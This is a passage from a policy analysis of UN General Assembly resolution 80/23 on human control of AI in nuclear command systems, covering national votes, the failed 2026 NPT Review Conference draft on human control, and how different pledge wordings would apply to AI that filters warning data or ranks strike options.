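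The UN made both transcripts by speech recognition, and they contain obvious errors. In one, Egypt's delegate refers to AI in the "NCT" of nuclear weapons. Some delegates also spoke through interpreters. The positions are clear enough, but the official records may word them differently.

### What the preamble fears

The UN General Assembly begins the preamble to resolution 80/23 by stating that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use. It then recalls the final document of its 1978 special session on disarmament, which said that all states should consider proposals for avoiding the use of nuclear weapons and preventing nuclear war.

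Mexico's decision to refer to the 1978 document was shrewd. India and Pakistan vote against paragraphs that tell them to join the NPT, but both cited the 1978 document with approval in the same committee. France abstained on Japan's nuclear resolution because it referred to the entry into force of the TPNW, the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Mexico's text names neither treaty, so states that usually object to one or the other needed a different reason to withhold support.

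One of the Assembly's two concerns about AI is that letting it drive decision-making in nuclear command, control and communications could reduce human control and oversight, distort the information behind a decision, and shorten the time to act. The Assembly considers this most dangerous at "the most sensitive and critical stages", such as the decision to launch, and warns that it could make "accidental, unintended or unauthorized" nuclear use more likely. The leaders of the five nuclear-weapon states had already acknowledged the danger of such use in January 2022, when they promised to guard against "unauthorized or unintended use". The Assembly's argument applies even if AI cannot launch missiles itself, because a president could still have to decide with distorted information and less time.

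The Assembly's second fear is about limits inherent in AI systems, which it lists as malfunction, exploitation, intrusion and bias. It says these could produce "hallucinations" (plausible but invented outputs) or other misleading results, which could in turn lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

The committee voted on this paragraph separately, and Switzerland abstained on it while supporting the resolution as a whole. One of its two reasons was that the reference to malfunction, exploitation and intrusion confused the general risks of digital systems with weaknesses specific to AI. This objection is right about malfunction and intrusion, which have threatened the computers in NC3 since the 1950s. It is less convincing about exploitation, because an adversary who corrupts a model's training data is using a weakness that a hand-written program does not have.

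Switzerland also thought the paragraph might overstate the risk by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. The wording does go from a flawed output to nuclear use without mentioning anyone who acts on that output. An error in early-warning software would normally have to mislead a person first, as the Assembly describes in the preceding paragraph.

### The pledges it cites

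The Assembly takes note of the Lima affirmation by China and the United States and of the broader commitment in the 2022 working paper. It quotes the latter, including the phrase "sovereign decisions", as French and British policy. Taking note of a statement neither approves nor rejects it, so Austria and Ireland could vote for the resolution without accepting that any state has a sovereign right to use nuclear weapons.

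The resolution names the United States only alongside China. It attributes the broader promise to France and Britain alone, although the United States made that promise with them in 2022. No delegation explained the omission in the committee on 30 October or 3 November. The United States may have asked for it, since the Trump administration did not restate the broader promise until its report to the NPT parties in spring 2026. Or Mexico may have wanted to name each country only once.

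After citing China and the United States, the Assembly urges "other similar explicit declarations". The drafters had cited the positions of all five nuclear-weapon states except Russia, so the request was evidently aimed first at Russia, and also at India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Requests are unusual in a preamble, and this one is easy to miss there.

### What the Assembly demands, urges and stresses

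The four operative paragraphs, which contain the Assembly's requests and decisions, differ in force and in whom they address.

| Paragraph | Verb | Addressed to | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demands | No state by name | Human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI |
| 2 | Urges | Nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so | Published policies and doctrines on human control, and voluntary reports about them |
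| 3 | Stresses | No state by name | An urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures |
| 4 | Decides | The Assembly itself | A place on the agenda of the session that opened in September 2026 |

The first three each apply "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". When Mexico introduced the draft, it explained that the sponsors did not want anyone to read the demand as consent to keeping the weapons.

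The General Assembly can only recommend, so "demands" is a strong verb for it to use. Of the 1 December resolutions summarised in the United Nations press release, resolution 80/23 is the only one in which the Assembly "demanded" something. In the others, the verbs were "urged", "called upon" or "decided".

The Assembly demands that human control and oversight be "maintained", which assumes that they already exist, and it accuses no government of having given them up. The demand covers NC3 systems, whereas China and the United States had spoken only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Read literally, it requires a person to control or oversee the software that sorts heat signatures and the network that carries the launch order. It also covers systems without AI, since the paragraph refers to NC3 systems "including" those that use it. Because the paragraph names no state, the demand applies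 to all nine nuclear-armed states.

The second paragraph uses a weaker verb than the first but asks for more. It asks governments to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control, which means stating that people stay in charge and explaining how this works in practice. France, the United Kingdom and the United States could claim to have affirmed human control in 2022. But none of the pledges cited in the preamble explains which tasks a government has automated, who checks the output or what happens if that person disagrees with it.

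The policies should also state that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. This could mean that no system may order a launch by itself, which no government in these debates has proposed allowing. But an automatic alarm that calls a president to an emergency conference also initiates a decision, in a sense. The sponsors presumably did not want to forbid such alarms, and the clause would have been clearer if it had referred to making or carrying out decisions.

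The request to publish how humans are kept in control is addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", the NPT's term. India told the committee on 30 October that it was "a responsible nuclear weapons state", but Mexico and the other NPT parties do not give it that status. Read in the treaty's sense, the request does not cover India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan, although the demand to keep humans in control still applies to them. The Secretary-General had addressed his June 2025 recommendation to every state that has nuclear weapons.

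The Assembly asks governments that adopt such policies to inform "relevant forums" about them, but does not name the forums or set a date. Reporting is voluntary, and each government may withhold whatever it thinks it must for its security, so a state could comply with a brief statement in a speech.

In the third paragraph, the Assembly stresses the need to develop common understandings, confidence-building measures and "other appropriate measures". It spreads this work across the UN's disarmament bodies, meetings of parties to relevant treaties and other multilateral or regional forums, each within its own mandate. Almost any forum, from the NPT Review Conference that was to meet five months later to the Conference on Disarmament, could therefore take up the work, but the paragraph makes none of them responsible for doing so.

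### The two votes

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, probably on Friday 31 October. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records votes on other nuclear drafts that day, and France gave its explanation of vote the same date. The Arms Control Association's date of 6 November cannot be right, because on the morning of 3 November several delegations explained votes they had already cast on the draft.

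The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. Twenty-two of the 193 members did not vote. On the same day, 45 states voted against the Assembly's yearly resolution in support of the TPNW, which means that many governments that reject that treaty did not vote against Mexico's text.

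Six of the nine states that voted against the resolution have nuclear weapons. Mennesson and Harjani write that all the nuclear weapons states either opposed it or abstained, so China must have abstained. India says that it abstained too, and so did Pakistan if Mennesson and Harjani count it as a nuclear weapons state.

Israel and North Korea spoke on other nuclear drafts on at least one of the two days covered by the transcripts cited here, but neither mentioned this one. North Korea said that no resolution of the committee should question its right to nuclear weapons or put it up for discussion. A government with that position is unlikely to accept a demand about its command system. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so a vote for human control over them would have been awkward.

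Argentina's vote is the strangest of the nine. In April 2025 it signed the Stockholm Initiative's request for a commitment to human control, but in December it voted against the resolution, which contained much the same request and others. On the same day, Argentina, Israel and the United States cast the only votes against a resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, so Argentina's vote on AI may reflect its alignment with Washington more than its view of command systems.

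### The complaint that the text ignored AI's benefits

After the vote, France's delegate read the committee a joint explanation from France, the United Kingdom and the United States. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) begins with the NPT, which the three states call the foundation for reaching a world without nuclear weapons, and restates their commitment to its disarmament article. They objected that Mexico's text did not mention the benefits of AI.

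Resolution 80/23 mentions possible benefits of AI, but critics could fairly object that they are all benefits for disarmament. In the last paragraph of the preamble, the Assembly takes into account "potential opportunities" for AI to improve the verification, irreversibility, transparency and accountability of nuclear disarmament, and says that these should be "fully explored". The Assembly does not mention AI that detects a false alarm sooner, or gives a leader a clearer picture and more time. It does say that applications related to nuclear weapons should contribute to risk reduction, but only as a wish about how governments develop them.

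Other delegations made a more careful version of this complaint. Australia welcomed the paragraph on opportunities but thought the text "would have benefited from more balance", since AI might help reduce nuclear risks and improve safety and security. Switzerland also wanted more on how AI could lower the risk of nuclear war. India said AI could have positive effects on NC3 itself, and that states should not stigmatise a technology as a whole.

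India's last point goes further than the text supports. The Assembly does not ask any state to keep AI out of NC3. By demanding control over systems "including those that integrate" AI, it accepts that such systems will exist. A state could install as much AI as it liked and still comply, provided that people controlled and oversaw it. The preamble does put more emphasis on dangers, with two paragraphs on them and one on opportunities. Those opportunities would matter most to a government that is reducing its arsenal, and none of the abstaining nuclear powers is known to be doing so.

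Japan abstained for the same reason, the need to balance risks and opportunities. It praised Mexico's efforts, called the topic important and said it wanted to continue the discussion. Its abstention is hard to reconcile with its April 2025 submission, because the resolution's second operative paragraph contains nearly the same request to the other nuclear-weapon states.

Australia, another American ally under a nuclear guarantee, also thought the text lacked balance but voted in favour. Its delegate said the resolution sent "an important demand signal" on human control and showed that other countries still expected openness about nuclear doctrines. The same concern about balance led another ally to abstain and the three Western nuclear powers to vote against the text.

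This makes it unlikely that balance alone decided the three powers' votes. They had already promised human control and could easily have affirmed it again. Mexico's text differs from their pledge in two ways that might matter more to them. It does not limit human control to "critical" actions, as their pledge does, and it asks for policies that show how control works in practice, which the three have never offered to publish.

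The United States also objected to repeated votes across the nuclear drafts. On 3 November its delegate complained that the committee held the same contentious votes every year and asked sponsors to bring their texts back every two or three years instead. In the American view, the obstacle to disarmament was the conduct of China and Russia, not a shortage of conferences, working groups or joint statements. The delegate did not single out the new resolution on AI, but its provision for returning to the subject the next year made it unwelcome on those grounds alone.

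### Russia's case for waiting

Russia announced its vote against the draft before the committee voted and urged others to join it. It gave four reasons:

- States should not separate the nuclear side of AI from the wider subject of strategic stability, the balance that is supposed to keep any nuclear power from gaining by striking first.
- The discussion belongs primarily to states that have nuclear weapons, because it touches on extremely sensitive matters.
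- The sponsors were prejudging the results of international talks on military AI that are far from finished.
- States have no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any declaration on the subject is speculative and open to conflicting readings.

The argument about definitions has the most support in the resolution's text. The Assembly demands "human control and oversight" but defines neither term. It does not say whether an officer who watches a screen and may intervene has control or only oversight. A government that had automated nearly everything could claim to comply, and another government could cite the same paragraph to accuse it of not complying.

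In the third operative paragraph, the Assembly calls for the common understandings that Russia says are missing. Russia could have objected only to making the demand before agreeing on definitions, but it also opposed the step that would have produced them. In its 2026 report to the NPT parties, Russia itself called human involvement "decisive" without waiting for definitions.

The objection about strategic stability fairly describes the resolution, which leaves out missile defence, long-range conventional missiles and everything else that Moscow considers part of the strategic balance. It is a less persuasive reason to vote no, because keeping a person in charge of a launch is useful to Russia whatever America builds, and no government would have to trade anything away to do it.

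According to the transcript, Russia's delegate said that the discussions should be held "primarily among states possessing nuclear weapons potential". This is milder than the version of Russia's position in which the Assembly must wait until the nuclear-weapon states have finished, because "primarily" leaves some room for others. The phrase also covers more countries than the five in the P5 process, since India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have nuclear weapons too, but Russia did not propose a meeting of all nine.

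India abstained, while Russia opposed the resolution, but India made a similar argument about concepts. It said that AI in NC3 was a very complex subject that needed more deliberation, partly because states do not share an understanding of the terms. In the same explanation, on record by 3 November 2025, India stated its position that humans would take decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### China and Pakistan

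China and Pakistan took part in the committee's debates on the nuclear drafts, but neither explained its vote on this one at the meetings of 30 October or 3 November. Either may have done so at the 31 October meeting or in writing. Their statements on other drafts give some idea of what they disliked about this one.

China's delegate spoke only about Japan's resolution on 30 October, objecting to its paragraphs on nuclear transparency. China said that some countries were trying to turn transparency measures into uniform standards, and that governments should take such measures voluntarily and in accordance with their national conditions. The second operative paragraph of Mexico's resolution asks the nuclear-weapon states to publish their doctrines on AI and to inform others about them. China resists this kind of transparency, which would explain why it did not vote in favour. However, the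 reports are voluntary and the preamble cites China's own affirmation with the United States, which would explain why it did not vote against.

If that reading is correct, the sponsors' concessions had some effect on China but did not win its support. If the resolution had required a report, China might well have joined the other four nuclear-weapon states in opposing it.

Pakistan's difficulty was probably with the forum. It told the committee that it would not be bound by any conclusion of an NPT Review Conference, and it criticised the TPNW because states had negotiated it outside the established disarmament machinery. It had already proposed talks in the Conference on Disarmament, where it can block proposals it opposes. Mexico's text allows for work there and in many other places, but it also refers the subject to meetings of treaty parties, which in practice include the NPT meetings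 that Pakistan does not attend as a party.

Speaking about resolutions on the humanitarian and ethical side of nuclear weapons, Pakistan also complained that debates ignore the "legitimate security concerns" of states that rely on these weapons to deter attack. Mexico's preamble opens by calling total elimination the only absolute guarantee and never mentions deterrence, so the complaint would also apply to it.

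### Supporters who wanted more

Egypt's explanation is the most useful guide to what was lost in the compromise. Egypt thanked Mexico for bringing "an issue of common concern" to the UN, but regretted that the final text gave up much of its ambition on disarmament and on what Egypt called disciplined risk reduction. It also regretted that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back" despite Mexico's efforts to accommodate them, and that the resolution deals only with command, control and communications when the risks of AI extend over the whole life cycle of nuclear weapons.

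The second regret is right that the concessions won no favourable votes from nuclear-armed states. But Switzerland said that the better balance of the text had contributed to its decision to vote in favour, and Australia's statement suggests the same. Without those changes, Mexico might have kept Egypt happier but lost the support of several of the governments closest to the nuclear powers.

Egypt is right that the resolution does not address the whole life cycle of nuclear weapons. AI could help to design warheads, maintain missiles or choose targets, and the Assembly's demand covers these uses only within NC3. But a wider scope would have made it harder to define human control, because a maintenance schedule does not need the kind of authorisation that a nuclear strike does. Egypt also asked for an urgent, evidence-based scientific discussion, which the resolution does not provide for.

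Switzerland's remaining doubts concern the same vagueness that Russia criticized. The Swiss delegate said that the text does not take account of what is specific to human control in the nuclear field and does not say concretely how the follow-up should proceed. Both criticisms are fair. Control over a radio link differs from control over a launch decision, but the first operative paragraph treats them alike. The third paragraph names types of forum but gives none of them a task. Russia concluded from such gaps that the Assembly should wait, whereas Switzerland thought it should do more work.

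Iran voted for the resolution, although it abstained on the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI in general. It called Mexico's text an urgent step towards transparency and accountability by the nuclear-weapon states, and said it underscored the need for "meaningful human control", a phrase the resolution does not contain. Iran also hoped that its own proposals would appear in "future iterations", which indicates that Mexico had turned some of them down.

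Zimbabwe said that its vote did not permit any use of nuclear weapons. It wanted the nuclear-weapon states to be held accountable for their disarmament obligations at NPT review conferences, which would be stricter than the voluntary reports in the text. New Zealand, which refuses to praise "responsible" nuclear behaviour in other resolutions, said simply that it was pleased to vote in favour.

Several supporters described a narrower demand than the one in the resolution they had voted for, which also covers the systems that feed decisions on nuclear use. Australia spoke of human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", Iran of nuclear decision-making, and Zimbabwe of decisions related to a launch, though Zimbabwe also wanted the command system protected from mistaken or malicious AI. In a dispute over how much early warning a government may automate, that government could quote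 these supporters' explanations to argue that only the final decision matters.

### What followed in 2026

The fourth operative paragraph added a sub-item to the 2026 agenda, under which governments could speak and table a new draft but did not have to do either. Unlike the 2024 resolution on military AI, resolution 80/23 did not ask the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, so delegations had no report on AI in NC3 to start from.

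Mennesson and Harjani consider the resolution a key platform for continuing the dialogue. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, is less positive. It calls the resolution a cautious move towards risk reduction, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The 2026 session gives some support to both views.

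Delegations did raise the subject. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reported India's October 2026 statement, which nearly repeated the country's explanation for abstaining a year earlier. The newspaper described growing anxiety about AI in nuclear command as a defining feature of the session, although it reported mainly on India's speech.

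No follow-up to resolution 80/23 could be found for the 2026 session. Jiji Press's report on the vote on Japan's resolution does not mention one, but one may still exist, since the committee passes dozens of texts each autumn and the press covers few of them. In 2025 the secretariat's full list of votes was dated 18 November, more than two weeks after the vote on the nuclear drafts.

A successor resolution would have had to choose between the requests that delegations made in 2025. Japan, India and Australia wanted more about AI's benefits, while Egypt thought that Mexico had already conceded too much. Switzerland's request for a concrete plan of work would be the easiest to add to the text, but a plan needs a body to carry it out. Mexico had recommended its first draft to the committee partly because it created no such body.

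## The 2026 NPT Review Conference

In December 2025, four of the five nuclear-weapon states voted against the General Assembly's demand for human control of nuclear command systems, and China abstained. Five months later, all five joined the other parties to the NPT in New York, where any one of them could block a text. If the conference had adopted a sentence on human control, it would have been the first that all five had accepted together. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, included one in his first draft on 6 May 2026. By 21 May he had removed it, and the conference ended the next day without agreeing on anything of substance.

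### What was at stake

The conference ran from 27 April to 22 May. The previous two conferences had failed, and Viet had warned that after another failure "[w]e may lose the credibility of the NPT itself" (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). New START had expired in February, so for the first time since 1972 no agreement limited the American and Russian arsenals. The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and again in 2026, although the sites were under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

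AI was a small item on the conference's agenda, but agreement on it looked more likely than on most other items. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states had by then accepted human control in some form, and this was the first large meeting of treaty parties since the UN General Assembly's vote. A sentence on human control would have been a much smaller concession for the five than most of what other states wanted, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

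The groups that might have pressed for the sentence did little to promote it. The Stockholm Initiative left its 2025 request for a commitment out of its statement to the conference. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve states, submitted a long working paper in March 2026. That paper, *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026), lists eleven kinds of measure that could reduce nuclear risk. One is "[m]inimizing vulnerabilities related to potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities", which repeats almost word for word a duty that drafters had proposed at the 2022 conference. The list does not mention AI or human control.

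This group includes Mexico, which had proposed resolution 80/23; Australia, which voted for it; and Japan, which abstained. The members may have settled on the older wording because they disagreed about the newer wording, but the paper gives no reason.

The joint statements focused on issues other than AI in nuclear command and control. The parties and signatories of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons attacked nuclear deterrence, saying it carries "potentially existential risks to humanity", according to *NPT News in Review* (2026), a newsletter from the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). On 21 May, France, the United Kingdom and the United States encouraged the five nuclear-weapon states to hold talks on strategic stability and to adopt "concrete risk reduction measures". The passages that Flatoff and Kimball quote do not mention the three states' 2022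 pledge on human control.

Viet therefore probably took the idea from individual states' speeches. He circulated his first draft ten days into the conference, and the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) describes it as an attempt to cover dozens of issues that delegations had raised in the general debate.

### The paragraph through five drafts

Viet issued a first draft, known as CRP.2 or the "zero draft", and four revisions. The table shows how the wording on human control and technology changed.

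| Date | Draft | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | CRP.2 | Effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times; measures against risks from emerging technologies, including "interference in communications and command and control" |
| 13 May | Rev.1 | Adds "in particular artificial intelligence" to the passage on emerging technologies |
| 17 May | Rev.2 | "[F]ull and effective maintenance at all times of human control" |
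| 21 May | Rev.3 | Human control gone; "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| 22 May | Rev.4 | Still only discussions of risks and benefits |

Many delegations supported the sentence in the first draft, but several thought it did too little about AI in NC3. Some also wanted it to oblige the nuclear-weapon states to ensure effective human control over decisions on nuclear use. That would have made clear who had to act, but it could have narrowed what they had to control. Human control "over nuclear weapons" might cover how a state stores, moves and arms its warheads, while control over decisions on use covers much less. Neither phrase clearly covers early-warning software, which the Assembly's demand did.

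In the first draft, Viet also proposed that states work on measures against interference in command systems and against the "entanglement" of conventional and nuclear forces. The Stockholm Initiative had made a similar request in 2025.

The 13 May revision named AI in paragraph 60. Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* presents the new wording as a response to several states that had asked for stronger language on AI. On 17 May, Viet added "full" to the call for human control. Hassan Elbahtimy, who analysed the drafts as they came out, quotes the phrase in *One Day To Go* (2026), but his quotation stops before the words that specify what humans were to control. If Viet had taken up the suggestion about decisions on use, the 17 May sentence was firmer in tone but narrower in scope than the 13 May version.

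Viet removed the sentence in the early hours of 21 May, when he cut the document from 93 operative paragraphs to 45 and from 19 preambular paragraphs to 7. He replaced it with one item in a list of subjects that the five might discuss to reduce risk. He also weakened the surrounding request. The second revision had urged the five to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war, such as keeping weapons at the lowest feasible level of alert. The third only called on them to "explore voluntary measures" and noted that no single set of measures suits everyone.

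The clause on technology shrank to a dialogue in 2026, as it had in 2022, but the final 2026 item also mentioned benefits. This suited France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had regretted that resolution 80/23 did not mention AI's benefits, though there is no evidence that they asked for the new mention.

### Whether Russia alone opposed the paragraph

The most specific account of who objected is the article *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026), by Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA. He writes that Russia "alone had opposed" the language on AI in nuclear command and control in earlier drafts, and later that Russia blocked the language and insisted on a version "so hedged as to be meaningless". He does not quote a Russian delegate, cite a document or say at which meeting this happened.

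The claim fits Russia's record of rejecting undefined terms for human control, as it did when it voted against resolution 80/23. On 14 May Russia also complained that the word "norm", in a phrase on nuclear testing elsewhere in the draft, was too "abstract". But a proposal to hedge the sentence on human control would have fit poorly with Russia's own report to the conference, which called the role of human involvement "decisive".

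The word "alone" is harder to accept. The Arms Control Association followed the debate on the first revision and named the states that objected. France and the United States opposed any reference to the TPNW, China disliked a call for multilateral arms control, and France and Russia resisted words that added urgency to disarmament. It named no state that objected to the paragraph on AI, and the only pressure it described on that paragraph came from states that wanted more. Flatoff and Kimball, who interviewed diplomats, attribute two other deletions on the last day to apparent Russian objections but do not discuss the deletion of human control. Elbahtimy writes that this deletion would ease the objections of "states reluctant to commit to binding constraints on military AI", which implies more than one state but names none. That description of the objection is generous, because a Review Conference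 document would not have been legally binding.

Rauf also seems to date the deletion slightly too late. He lists it among the changes in the final version of 22 May, but Elbahtimy had found the words missing a day earlier.

The silence of the other accounts does not rule out that Russia or another government was responsible for the removal. The sentence was still in the draft on 17 May, so the decision to remove it came in the last week of the conference. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that plenary sessions were closed that week and that, on Monday 18 May, delegations spent two sessions on the preamble without finishing it. The paragraph on human control came much later in the text, so a government that disliked it would have had good reason to tell Viet so in private.

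Other governments also had reasons to object. The United States opposes international rules on AI, and China resists requests for openness about its nuclear forces. Viet may also have removed the sentence without a firm objection from anyone, while cutting the document by half. Elbahtimy thinks that many of the changes in that draft were meant to pre-empt objections from the nuclear-armed powers. Russia probably objected, given Rauf's experience and Russia's past statements, but the published evidence does not show that it was the only state to do so.

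None of these accounts includes any government's stated reason for opposing the sentence. The closest substitute is Russia's explanation of its 2025 vote.

### Why the conference adopted nothing

A dispute about Iran ended the conference. Viet's first draft expressed concern about both Iran's failure to meet its safeguards obligations and attacks on its nuclear facilities. Iran objected to being singled out by name, and the United States objected to the passage on the attacks. On 13 May, Viet removed that passage but kept a softened paragraph on Iran's programme. On 21 May, he replaced that paragraph with the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". In the last version, he put the paragraph containing this statement in brackets, which in UN drafting mark text that states have not agreed on.

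Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and also objected that the document no longer condemned the attacks. Viet consulted delegations through Friday 22 May and then announced that he would not put the text to a decision.

The conference president never put the document to a decision, so no state formally blocked it. "No one blocked consensus because I understood that there was no consensus," he told reporters, according to a commentary by Sethi and Samudra (2026) for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. Rauf reports that China suggested this approach. It meant that neither Iran nor the United States had to block consensus formally, as Russia had in 2022.

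The two governments still blamed each other. The American representative said his delegation had been ready to join a consensus on the fourth revision and that Iran had held the other parties "hostage", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Iran's representative accused two nuclear-armed states of attacking his country and then misusing the conference to distort the facts. Russia regretted that Viet had not presented the text for adoption.

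Sethi and Samudra argue that the parties failed collectively because of divisions in the treaty that have grown for decades. Viet said he had met "difficulties" in more than one section, though he called the line on Iran "a very important reason" for the impasse. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) also gives the U.S.-Iran dispute as the immediate cause, but accuses all five nuclear-weapon states of intimidating other delegations to keep concrete steps on disarmament out of the text. If that is right, most of the parties were also unhappy with the document, although they might have let it pass, as most did in 2022.

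AI did not cause the collapse. Viet had removed the contested sentence at least a day before, and the United States and Russia both regretted the loss of a text that no longer contained it. In the closing speeches that the United Nations summarised, no speaker gave AI as a reason for the failure.

The removal therefore gained nothing, and it may have weakened the position of those who support human control, because states continue to cite drafts that a conference never adopted, as the Stockholm Initiative did with the 2022 text. The final 2026 text contains the same modest request for discussion, and anyone looking for human control will have to go back to an abandoned revision.

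### What an agreed sentence would have added

Resolution 80/23 received 118 votes in favor, none from a nuclear-armed state. If the conference had adopted the sentence from the second revision, Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States would all have accepted it, and no government could have dismissed it as other countries' opinion. Russia would have taken on the most new obligations, since it had never agreed to a text on human control over nuclear weapons with another government.

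An NPT commitment also tends to last longer than a sentence agreed between two leaders. The parties still measure one another against promises made in 1995, 2000 and 2010, and most delegations praised the first draft for saying that those promises remain valid. The United States objected in 2019 to reaffirming past commitments, and it could have done the same with this one. But a state that drops an agreed NPT commitment has to explain itself to the other parties every few years. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 May, during the conference, but the Arms Control Association's account of that meeting gives no sign that they repeated the 2024 affirmation by Biden and Xi.

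In other respects the Assembly's resolution is stronger. Its demand also covers India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, and it asked the five nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on human control. The published accounts of Viet's drafts give no sign that he asked for such policies. He also did not define human control, so the five could have agreed to the sentence while each meant something different by it.

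A separate proposal in the third revision might have helped with that problem. Viet proposed that future review conferences give each of the five a session on its national report, and that the UN disarmament office collect questions from other states in advance. The American and Russian reports of 2026 both contain statements on human control, so a delegation could have asked Russia how much of the work machines could do under its term "decisive", or asked the United States which parts of its warning system use AI and who checks the results. Elbahtimy calls the proposal the most concrete element in the draft and says the five had been reluctant to accept such a mechanism.

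According to Rauf, Viet had moved these discussions from open plenary meetings to private ones by the final version. After the collapse, the United States proposed adopting the section on the review process as a separate decision, and Japan agreed. China and Russia opposed taking one part out of the package, and Viet concluded that there was no consensus on the proposal either.

On AI, the draft that came closest to adoption would have added very little to General Assembly resolution 80/23. At most, it would have committed the five nuclear-weapon states to explore voluntary measures, which could have included discussions of emerging technology. It could even have set back efforts on AI, because a nuclear-weapon state that rejected the Assembly's demand could then have replied that the NPT parties had asked, by consensus, only for discussions. The parties hold their next preparatory meeting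 in 2028 and their next Review Conference in 2031.

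## What the different wordings of human control commit a state to

The sentence that Viet cut from the 2026 draft would have let each nuclear-weapon state decide what human control meant. The wordings still on record share this weakness, but they differ a good deal in scope. A command system could satisfy the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima and still break the 2022 pledge by France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Resolution 80/23 covers more of the command equipment than either statement.

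### What each wording covers

The Lima sentence requires human control only "over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It allows governments to automate detection, assessment and the preparation of strike options before that decision, and the transmission of the order after it.

Controlling a decision requires less than making it. The Arms Control Association distinguishes a human "in the loop" from one "on the loop", who can only stop an action already under way. If software would order a launch unless the President cancelled it within five minutes, his government could still claim that he controlled the decision. No state has proposed such a system, but the Lima wording does not clearly exclude it.

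India's wording may be stricter. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, quotes Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri as saying in February 2026 that the decision "would be taken by humans", which would rule out giving humans only a veto. The Arms Control Association gives a different quotation from what seems to be the same speech, a promise that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". That version covers more decisions but requires less human involvement in them.

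The 2022 pledge covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and the Seoul summit document repeats the phrase. The wording therefore applies to warning, assessment and advice before the decision, and to the order and launch after it. It exempts only actions that a state does not consider critical.

The three governments have never listed the critical actions, but Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that nuclear doctrines offer some clues. Under Russia's doctrine of November 2024, for example, receiving data on a ballistic missile launch is a step towards nuclear use. A state whose doctrine makes such data a condition for firing can hardly deny that the software producing it is critical. Russia has not joined the pledge, but the doctrines of the states that have could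 be checked in the same way.

The United States has since changed its own wording. In its 2022 posture review, it promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions. In its 2026 report to the NPT parties, it promised one "for informing and executing" them. Removing "critical" might extend the promise to every action, however minor, but with "all actions" also gone, one person somewhere in the process might be enough.

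In resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly demands human control and oversight of systems, whereas the 2022 pledge covers critical actions. The Assembly's wording avoids the argument over what is critical because it applies to every system in NC3. But governments disagree on what NC3 includes. According to Su and colleagues, the American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision-making and directing forces, while in China the term refers mainly to software for command-and-control systems. A Chinese official could therefore accept the Assembly's demand and still think it doesn't cover early-warning satellites.

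None of the three wordings covers AI in conventional weapons that can threaten a nuclear force. Su and colleagues note that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars in 2024 and 2025. A government that has lost part of its warning network may make a worse decision, even if people firmly control its NC3.

### A model that filters warning data

Suppose a trained model sorts satellite readings, discards nearly all of them and alerts a command centre when it finds a probable missile.

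The Lima sentence permits AI to discard a reading without conditions, since no one has yet made a decision about nuclear use. Under the 2022 pledge, whether this is allowed depends on whether discarding a reading counts as a critical action. A discarded reading poses less risk of accidental war than a false alarm. In 1983, a malfunction in Oko, the partly automated Soviet early-warning system, falsely indicated an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. A check like his would satisfy the pledge, at least if the officer has evidence other than the alarm itself.

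Soviet practice also shows how closely a warning can be tied to a launch. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a study of Soviet and Russian command systems, the supreme commander could issue a launch order only after the system had transmitted a "missile attack" signal. This guarded against a mistaken order, and a first strike would have required the military leadership to generate the signal by hand. If enough sensors reported an attack, however, the signal might travel to the top without the duty officers confirming it. In such a system, the filter helps unlock the weapons as well as inform the leader, so a government could not plausibly call it non-critical.

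Resolution 80/23 allows the filter if people control and oversee it. Only a very literal reading of the clause that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use would rule out the filter, because that reading might cover an automatic alarm.

### A model that ranks strike options

In the next case, an attack appears to be under way and a leader has a few minutes to decide. A model compares forty prepared strike plans with the latest data and displays the three it ranks highest.

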